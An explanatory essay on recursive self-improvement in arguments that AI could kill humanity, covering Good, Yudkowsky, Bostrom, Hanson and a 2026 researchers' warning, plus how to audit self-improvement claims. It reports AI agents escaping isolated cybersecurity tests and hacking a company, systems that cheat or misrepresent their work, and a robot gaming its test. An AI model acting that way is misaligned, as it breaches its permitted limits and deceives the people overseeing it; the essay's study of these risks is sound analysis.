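# Recursive self-improvement in arguments that AI could kill humanity: which systems would improve, and by how much

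## What do the arguments say self-improvement would lead to?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which then does the same, over repeated rounds, with or without human help. Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed it since at least the 1960s. It is central to the debate over whether AI could kill humanity, because many people who think it could expect the dangerous system to emerge quickly from such a process. They call the fast version an intelligence explosion, in which the pace of improvement keeps rising and ability grows very far in a short time. In the usual account, the result is a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

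These definitions leave open what kind of machine does the improving. The current debate is mostly about large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, so judging the argument is easier if you know roughly how companies make them.

### How companies make a new model

A language model is a program that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers. Engineers write the arithmetic that turns text and weights into probabilities, but they do not write the weights. A programmer might work out what ordinary code will do by reading it, but nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its weights.

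Training finds the weights. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The training program feeds in a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Over a text of $N$ tokens, the quantity to bring down is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

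where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model assigns to it. A perfect predictor would score zero. Real text is too unpredictable for that, but a model gets closer by picking up grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning, which is why a predictor of text can answer questions at all.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier judges whether each one is right, and the training program changes the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The verifier can be a proof checker, a test suite, a game's rules, a person or another model. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.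 He also warns that progress on checkable tasks does not show progress on the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

All this takes computing power, or compute, which comes from thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single training run can last three months or more. Companies also need compute to run the finished model, and the amount they have determines how many copies can work at once.

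To make a new model, researchers first test changes on small models, and engineers assemble the data and write the training code. The long training run follows, then reinforcement learning, testing and release. The company wraps the model in a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Using the model does not normally change its weights. The company usually replaces it with a new model trained with the earlier one's help. The earlier model can help by writing code or producing training material. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck on a loop in which the previous model helps to generate data for the next.

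### The argument in six premises

Writers put the argument in different ways, but most versions fit this outline:

1. Some AI system becomes good at designing AI systems.
2. It uses that skill to improve itself or to build a better successor.
3. The improved system is better at design as well, so the rounds repeat.
4. The repeated rounds produce a system that far exceeds humans.
5. That system's goals are not ours.
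6. It is able to disempower or kill us, and its goals give it a reason to.

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. If each round's gain is half the previous one, improvement can continue forever while the total gain stays below twice the first. An AI could satisfy premise 5 without malice if it were indifferent to people and had another use for the things they need to live. Premise 6 requires a way for the AI to turn intelligence into force, since a system that can only think would not harm anyone.

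People who share the conclusion give very different weight to the self-improvement step, which consists of premises 2 and 3. Some think it is necessary, because no system could otherwise get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. Their argument would fail if self-improvement were shown to always stall. Others think the danger would exist anyway, but that self-improvement would bring it sooner and with less warning. For them, the same finding would mean there was more time. The finding would make no difference if ordinary human research could also reach superintelligence and the rest of the argument still applied, because the self-improvement step would then be dispensable.

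### Good's last invention and Yudkowsky's seed

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, quotes the passage near its start, ending with the line that the first ultraintelligent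 machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

But in the extract on Bookmate, Good's sentence continues with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he had already named utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible outcomes, and he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

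Good's machine surpasses people by definition, before the first round of improvement begins. The explosion widens an existing gap, so his view is closest to those that treat self-improvement as a cause of speed. His claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow assumes, without argument, that each new machine would be better by a worthwhile margin or would arrive sooner than the last. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century, and none did.

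Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, dropped the requirement that the first machine be superhuman. In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI*, he claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, describes one that starts with minimal intelligence and improves over many rounds, without human intervention, to the human level and beyond.

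*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) made a single seed AI its default scenario. One table compares the cautious assumptions of a forecaster with those of a safety engineer. The forecaster assumes that self-improvement is slow and depends on human help. The engineer, like a bridge designer who plans for more and heavier traffic than anyone expects, must assume that the AI will reach superintelligence within "weeks or hours" and that there is no room for a single unrecoverable error on the way.

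On that reading, weeks or hours would be only a safety margin, but Yudkowsky added that he also thought the very rapid takeoff was the most likely course. The first self-modifying AI to pass the human level would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and he derived this power directly from the speed at which self-improvement could run. Of all the main statements, this one comes nearest to making self-improvement necessary, though Yudkowsky also cited the option of adding hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. Nobody in 2001 had a seed AI to measure, so he based the timing on reasoning about what self-modifying code might do.

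In a slightly later message, *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky distinguished weak self-improvement, in which an outside process improves the system without getting any stronger itself, from strong self-improvement, in which the system changes the process that improves it. Ordinary learning is weak in this sense. So is a training run, because it changes the weights but not the training program.

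Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the danger is in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, quoted in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the transcript of a talk. He wrote that one of the most critical points about AI is that it might gain intelligence extremely fast, and that the obvious reason to suspect this is recursive self-improvement. On his account, an AI that becomes smarter also becomes better at writing the parts of an AI, including its own. Human science also builds on itself, but the brains that do the science are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later described their institute's whole purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion.

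### A fast takeoff, and an argument that can do without one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the first systematic book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished three speeds at which human-level AI might become superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would leave time to build institutions and learn from mistakes. In a fast one, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to respond, and the leading project could gain a lead large enough to control the world, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. Self-improvement is a main reason to expect a faster takeoff, since past a certain point the system would do most of the work of improving itself. In a passage that also appears in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Bostrom suggested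 that the final stage might take "days rather than years".

For Bostrom, then, self-improvement matters mainly because it would speed up the takeoff. The underlying danger comes from what he calls the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence would do. A slow takeoff would leave more time to work on that problem and make it less likely that one project ends up far ahead of all the others, but it would not solve the problem.

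In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, relied much less on self-improvement. Their central claim, which Ethics Unwrapped quotes in part, is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone dies. The claim does not depend on whether the AI improved itself to get there. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the thesis as loss of control by default. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this because training shapes a model's weights toward whatever scores well, and they think nobody knows how to make it produce the goals that people intend.

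In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their case does not depend on an AI discovering how to improve itself and then becoming superintelligent at unprecedented speed, though they think this could happen. In the book's fictional account of extinction, an AI called Sable considers setting off an intelligence explosion but holds off because it has not yet worked out how to keep a more capable version loyal to its goals. Yudkowsky's 2025 argument therefore doesn't require self-improvement, whereas in 2001 he derived the machine's power from it. The newer argument is harder to refute with evidence about self-improvement, but it still needs premise 4 to hold, and without self-improvement that depends on human researchers.

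Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, reports that most researchers worried about AI are much less convinced that a single AI will rapidly gain the ability to defeat all of humanity. Even proponents of *AI 2027*, a forecast the reviewer considers relatively extreme, expect several competing AIs to grow more capable over a period of years, with many chances for people to catch them. Slower improvement is not necessarily safe, though. The safety researcher Paul Christiano long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports his warning of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, so he seems to have lost confidence in at least one of those beliefs.

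### The researchers' warning of September 2026

The 22 people who signed the paper by Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan 2026), they wrote in a personal capacity. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. This defines an explosion by its pace, whereas Good's machine had to reach a certain level of ability. An explosion in the 2026 sense could therefore in principle begin and then stop well short of superintelligence, although the signatories think AI could rapidly overtake human experts in most fields.

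The mechanism they describe has no program that rewrites itself in isolation. AI systems join a company's research and development (R&D) and in effect enlarge its workforce; this workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. The authors estimate how large it could be. OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about $5 \times 10^5$ tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which the authors take as one researcher's working day. Division gives

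$$\frac{10^{13}}{5\times 10^{5}} = 2\times 10^{7},$$

or twenty million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way they settle on a range from two million to two hundred million. Frontier companies, those that build the most capable models, now employ thousands. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's. It also counts heads, and twenty million researchers who wait for the same chips to run their experiments would not do twenty million people's work. The authors list that among the frictions, together with diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation and long training runs.

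They argue that extinction could follow from a loss of human oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and lose the expertise to fix them. Misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, could then corrupt the training of their successors or act outside the environments meant to contain them. At the extreme, they argue, this loss of control could end in the marginalization or extinction of humanity. They also warn that an intelligence explosion may leave society too little time to adapt, and that whoever controls the systems may escape every existing check on power.

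In these arguments, self-improvement speeds up AI development and leads to a loss of oversight, but things can go wrong without it, as the authors' own example illustrates. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without authorization and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No intelligence explosion had taken place. The authors also say an intelligence explosion might do less harm than they fear. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, and experiments, supply chains and regulation would slow down even a superhuman system.

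The paper reports that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its R&D work while people supervised only at a high level, compared with 1% in March. The best systems can finish research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that took experts seconds in 2023. One automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat laxer than at the main conference.

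AI systems do not yet improve themselves without human help, however. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, and current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) noted that humans still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Clark's more modest claim from October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

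Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the signatories regard such an explosion as far from certain. Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains from automated R&D have not reached the threshold that would trigger one, but that newer systems are likely approaching it. They concede that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define exactly, and leave that to future work.

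## Which system is supposed to improve itself?

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a single program, while Chan and colleagues had a whole company in mind. Both count as recursive self-improvement, but we may learn very little about one from a finding about the other. Salvaggio asks what the "self" is and suggests looking at where people draw the boundary around the system. The training program, the chips and the people who choose the tasks are part of the self if the boundary goes around the company, but they are outside help if it goes around a language model alone.

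### Six candidates

Writers on the subject have had at least six systems in mind, listed here roughly in order of size.

| System | What changes | What changes it | What it needs from outside | Does the gain carry into the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer, revised while the model runs | The text of the answer | The same model, criticising its own draft | A test, a search result or some other check | No, unless someone saves the answer |
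| A model's weights | Billions of numbers | A training program, using text that the model wrote or graded | Computing power, tasks and a verifier | Yes, the next round starts from the new weights |
| The scaffold around a model | Instructions, tools, memory and control code | The model inside it, or another model | A trained model and a way to score each version | Yes, for as long as someone keeps the files |
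| A successor trained from scratch | A new set of weights, while the old model stays as it was | Engineers and earlier models, which supply code and data | Chips, data and a long training run | Yes, through the new model and the methods behind it |
| A company | Its models, code, methods, staff and stock of chips | Staff and models working together | Chips, electricity, investors and customers | Yes, though people and ideas can leave |
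| The wider economy | Chip designs, factories, power supply and the industries behind them | Many firms, each using the others' products | Raw materials, energy and time to build | Yes, and it spreads to competitors |

Revising an answer gives the least lasting gain. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, the model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. This doesn't change the weights, so the model is exactly as able after the task as it was before. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on self-improvement, found that revision works only as well as the feedback behind it. An influential result in the survey is that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make an answer worse. In another study, nine models revised literary translations in seven language pairs, improving fluency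 and style more reliably than faithfulness to the original.

Training that changes a model's weights has lasting effects. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count such training as self-improvement only if the loop runs without people continually labelling or correcting the outputs, and each round builds on the one before. A model can still qualify if it trains against a proof checker written by people or learns from a different, stronger model. All of this is still weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's terms.

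The scaffold comes closest to the seed AI. It consists of ordinary text and code, so a model can read it, edit it and run the new version, as several research systems already do. But most of a language model's ability lies in its weights, which don't change when it rewrites its scaffold.

When an AI builds a successor, it is debatable whether the AI has improved *itself*. A forum post titled *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* contrasts an "easy" version with a "hard" one. In the easy version, AI researchers replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the hard version, an AI changes more than its weights and keeps its memories and goals, but can learn or run more efficiently. The post's example, which the post calls completely unrealistic, is a language model that swaps some of its internal components for a different kind of network without wrecking itself.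 The argument that AI could kill humanity works with either version, since it only requires each system to be better at design than the last. The difference could matter a great deal to the AI, though, because a successor need not inherit its memories or goals. This is why the fictional Sable held off from building a more capable version.

A company can get better at making AI even if none of its AI systems changes itself. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people there wrote code and documents themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. The people, the models and the computing budget all changed over those years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to any improvement.

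In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists six feedback loops that cut across these systems. AI could modify its own scaffold, adjust its own weights, make the next model more capable, make training more efficient so that the next model arrives sooner, design better chips for existing factories, or develop new ways of making faster chips. The time one round takes, which Ord calls the generation time, varies widely between loops. A scaffold can change between tasks, a training run can last months, and a new way of making chips may need a new factory.

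The widest version treats the whole economy as the system. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) quotes economists who separate two loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one field speed up research in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more investment, which raises output again. Other writers exclude both loops and use "software intelligence explosion" to mean an explosion that comes from better algorithms alone. In the strictest version, the stock of chips stays fixed. The distinction matters because evidence that chip factories are slow to build would be strong evidence against an explosion that needs new chips, but hardly any against one driven only by software.

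### Has it already begun?

In their survey, Chen and colleagues classify methods by what they improve and who checks the improvement. A system might improve its behaviour in use (393 papers), the model itself through training (340), the evaluator used to decide what counts as better (318), or the research process (139). The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may be used to judge the changes while people audit the results, or the system may approve and apply its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the research uses the second arrangement.

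The evaluator is the same thing as the verifier, and it is not specific to any of the six systems. Chen and colleagues give it a separate category because "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". A system that can rewrite its evaluator can also raise its score by lowering the standard. They therefore distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism by which it improves. Almost everything they surveyed is bounded self-refinement.

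The grid is useful but has some obvious gaps. It has no place for chips or the economy. If one system improved its answers, then its verifier and then its research methods, it would appear in three separate boxes, with nothing to show that the improvements were connected. The sorting relied largely on keywords in titles and abstracts, and one person made the corrections. The grid covers AI companies, which are probably furthest along, only to the extent that they publish.

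Ord defines recursive self-improvement very broadly. He includes cases where people still do almost all the work, where an AI edits its own files, and where it builds an entirely new system. The process may explode, speed up progress by some fixed multiple, or quickly fizzle out. His early examples include an AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and another that found a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022.

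Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, whom Cunningham quotes, use the term much more narrowly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In June 2026 they wrote that "we are not there yet", though recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense has arguably been under way for a decade. Clark has since proposed separate names for two versions. The "maximalist" version is an AI that designs its successor on its own, and the "prosaic" version is a compounding rise in the productivity of AI companies. Announcements that recursive self-improvement has begun usually make sense only for the prosaic version, but the most frightening predictions tend to assume the maximalist one.

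Another way to place a system between those extremes is to ask what would happen if the people left. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, also in Cunningham's collection, names three milestones for any sector of work. At *adequacy*, AIs could just barely keep the sector going without people. At *parity*, removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would raise productivity. A company could pass parity before adequacy, while its AIs still depended on people for a few essential jobs. It might then be making progress much faster than before, with human staff who understood little of it.

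### One program or many firms?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". The exchange makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson thought it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, but he doubted that one machine, in one place, would get there far ahead of everyone else. Much of the debate was therefore about which system does the improving.

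Hanson started from the fact that tools help make other tools. If tool A helps improve B, and B helps improve A, both may get better quickly for a while. He thought that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out, and that at most three in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company called UberTool, which finds an especially promising set of tools and keeps the improvements to itself. It keeps improving them until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

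Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the computer mouse and a working hypertext system, and demonstrated both in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later and the team broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart had most of the key insights, but Hanson argued that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If that was true of UberTool, he saw no reason why it wouldn't also be true of a small team with an AI.

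Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had been too loose. He put most weight on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds into its own further work or changes how it is built. He thought this, together with the way early wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. A better mind would help with everything, including the design of minds, while a better mouse helps an engineer a little. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should build up a larger advantage than human teams with tools.

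Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, and Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. The lead is larger when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller when rivals can see what the leader is doing, when everyone uses the same standards and when firms buy from one another. Hanson believed that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily, and he expected that to continue.

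Today's AI companies look a lot like UberTool because they use their own products to build the next ones. But they also sell those products, so other firms get much of the benefit. They employ thousands of people, buy chips from other companies and compete with several rivals of similar ability. In a later passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson described the scenario he doubted as one AI and a small team, starting with resources that are tiny on a global scale. No leading AI company fits that description. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong discussion of whose predictions were better, says that even in the models of progress most favourable to Yudkowsky, computing power usually accounts for about half of the progress. That is a reader's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the industry's heavy demand for chips.

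On recursivity, the companies are closer to what Yudkowsky described. A company can put a new coding model to work on its successor as soon as the model is finished, without waiting for thousands of outside users to discover its uses. Companies also keep some improvements private. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic commissioned a report on its own progress from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and then redacted the evidence METR had found most useful because that evidence might help competitors develop similar techniques.

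Hanson has been right so far about who does the improving, but one competitor could still pull far ahead of the others without anything like a lone program improving itself. Ord points out that faster progress widens the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If a company three months ahead began to advance ten times as fast, its lead would soon be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace, even if its nearest rival sped up just as much.

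### How to tell whether something improves itself

Suppose a company announces that its coding agent, a model with a scaffold that lets it write and run programs, has improved itself and now solves 70% of a set of tasks instead of 50%. To judge the claim, you would need to know whether the weights changed or only the scaffold, what the score measures, and whether the agent used the same tasks to choose its changes. You would also need to know the budget, and to compare the result with what the original agent could do with equal computing power and more attempts. Finally, you would need a list of outside inputs, including any repairs people made along the way, and the number of rounds, since a single gain could be a one-off.

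Selection alone can make a useless loop look successful. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens when a loop tests a starting system and $N$ proposed changes on the same noisy test, and accepts any change that beats the best score so far. Suppose that none of the changes helps and that the errors are independent. The $i$-th score is then the highest so far with probability $1/i$, so the expected number of accepted changes is

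$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1}\frac{1}{i}.$$

With 99 proposals, this comes to about 4.2 apparent improvements. If the errors follow a bell curve, the final score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the starting score, even though the system has not improved. The solution is to test the result on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

New tasks do not help if the judge keeps accepting the same kinds of wrong answers. In one self-play experiment that Chen and colleagues discuss, the share of a model's answers that its own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was actually correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. In a robotics study, accepted changes passed their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed its intended task. It had learned to stop exactly on the edge of the zone that the test counted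 as reaching the target. People also repaired the scaffold about twice for every change to the robot's skills that the loop accepted.

Even a large, real gain would show only that the agent had become a better product. The entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines the term as improving one's own *ability to make* improvements. A coding agent might get much better at fixing web pages without getting any better at designing coding agents.

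To test for this, Chen and colleagues recommend what they call a swap test. Take the part of the system that proposes improvements, the improver, as it was at the start and as it is now. Let each version work on identical copies of the same starting system with the same budget, and compare the results on fresh tasks. If $g(s, I)$ is the average gain when improver $I$ works on starting system $s$, the later improver is better for that system when

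$$g(s, I_{\text{later}}) > g(s, I_{\text{earlier}}).$$

A single run can't show whether the improver is getting better, because the system it works on changes too. Suppose two systems both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If a run reaches the first system early and the second later, the improver will seem to have become eight times as good even if it hasn't changed. Conversely, gains may shrink near the top of a test even while the improver gets better.

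The audit covers papers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it and report an experiment. Chen and colleagues found 114 by 17 October 2026, and 90 of these describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Among those 90 papers, 81 tested the result on something beyond the tasks used for development, but only 54 used tasks that had played no part in any selection. 33 compared the loop with another method on an equal budget, and 20 ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results.

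Twenty-six of the 90 claimed to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three of these made a comparison to support the claim, and 22 of those comparisons favoured the new method. Only four started an earlier and a later improver from the same point with the same budget. Seven compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver was fixed. This shows whether letting the improver change was worthwhile, but not whether the later version would beat the earlier one from the same start.

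The swap tests gave encouraging but mixed results. In MetaRSI, one of the four, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system and the updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy. The later version also did better in two others. The fourth, STOP, found a better improver when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models. AIDE², which is not among the 26, ran the same kind of test three times for each improver. The two improvers ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and AIDE² calls the result inconclusive.

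These figures describe how researchers tested their systems, so a missing test does not mean that a system failed to improve. The figures may overstate how well the systems were tested, because an AI assistant did the first round of coding. When a person independently checked 30 of the papers, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. Among the self-described recursive systems in that sample, 45% used tasks that had played no part in selection, compared with 60% in the full set.

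The audit also misses much of the work at the companies where an intelligence explosion would most likely begin, because that work never appears in papers. In principle, a swap test for a company could give last year's model and this year's model the same unfinished research project, with the same chips, staff and deadline, and compare the successors they produce. At full scale, that would mean paying for an extra training run. Comparing the company's progress this year with last year's is far cheaper, but the company will also have bought chips and hired people in the meantime, and either could account for the difference.

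## How much improvement would it take?

Writers use different measures for how much AI systems would have to improve before they could overpower humanity. Some describe a level of ability, such as "better than any human scientist". Others count copies of an AI and measure their speed, or look at test scores, the length of the tasks an AI can finish, effective compute, or how much faster progress has become. You can convert some of these figures into others if you accept certain assumptions, but nobody knows how to convert any of them into the ability to overpower humanity. A company could therefore show that its AI systems are getting better at building AI systems and still not know how close they are to having that ability.

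### Six measures of improvement

Comparing an AI with people is the oldest method and the easiest to understand, but it works badly for a system with uneven abilities. If a model writes better proofs than most mathematicians but can't run a small shop, whether it is above human level depends on which work you care about.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a powerful AI whose makers could run millions of copies on the computers that trained it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Counting a million copies at ten times human speed as ten million workers only makes sense for jobs that people can split up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person, whereas someone who worked ten times as fast would experience ten days for every day that passed for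 everyone else. Extra speed is therefore worth more than the same multiple of extra copies. Neither is a good measure of ability, since a million copies of a model that misses the flaw in a proof may all miss the same flaw.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, assumes that a model with ability $C_m$ will score

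$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

on a benchmark of difficulty $D_b$, where $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half marks. Epoch looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the known scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5 is not 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any useful sense. It does make sense to compare rates, and to say that scores are rising twice as fast as before.

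The best ECI score has lately risen by about 15 points a year. At double that rate, it would gain two years' worth of progress in one year, or 30 points, one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, illustrates two years' progress with Claude. In late 2023 it was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo, and by late 2025 Anthropic said it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app. But nobody has published an ECI score at which an AI could overpower humanity, so we can't tell whether another 30 points would cover most of the remaining distance or hardly any of it. Anthropic and OpenAI also calculate their own versions of the index, and points on different versions may not be equivalent.

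Task length is easier to picture. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* credits this method with putting tests of very different difficulty on one scale, from software chores that take a person a second to research problems that take a full working day. The length is how long the task would take a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

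Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that METR's task lengths correlate fairly well with Anthropic's version of the ECI, so you can roughly estimate one from the other. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* used this correlation to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, could complete half of the tasks that take people more than two working weeks. Such an estimate extends a trend beyond the tasks used to establish it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

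The length of task that AI can complete depends heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That would mean the agents succeed half the time on OpenAI tasks of only a few hours, far below the two weeks estimated for a different model on METR's kind of task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

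### Why "twice as fast" can also mean "ten times as fast"

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a better training method lets a company get the same model from half the computing power, its effective compute has doubled. In symbols, $E = A \times C$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $C$ is training compute. Their growth rates add up:

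$$g_E = g_A + g_C.$$

This makes it possible to convert one kind of speed-up into another. Suppose AI doubles the growth of effective compute while the supply of training compute grows as before. Algorithms have to provide all of the extra growth, so their own growth rate must rise from $g_A$ to $2g_A + g_C$, or by a factor of

$$2+\frac{g_C}{g_A}.$$

Algorithmic progress must become three times as fast if algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra gets the same range, then widens it to between two and three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

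The researchers must speed up even more, because new algorithms require experiments as well as labour, and experiments need chips. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so progress depends on the square root of their product. Without extra compute for experiments, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. She suggests a factor of about ten today, because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

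A company could therefore be making AI progress twice as fast while its researchers work ten times as fast. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before over roughly the same period. Under Cotra's model, both figures could be right, but people are not very good at guessing how long their work would have taken without help, so the fact that the figures are compatible is only weak evidence for either one.

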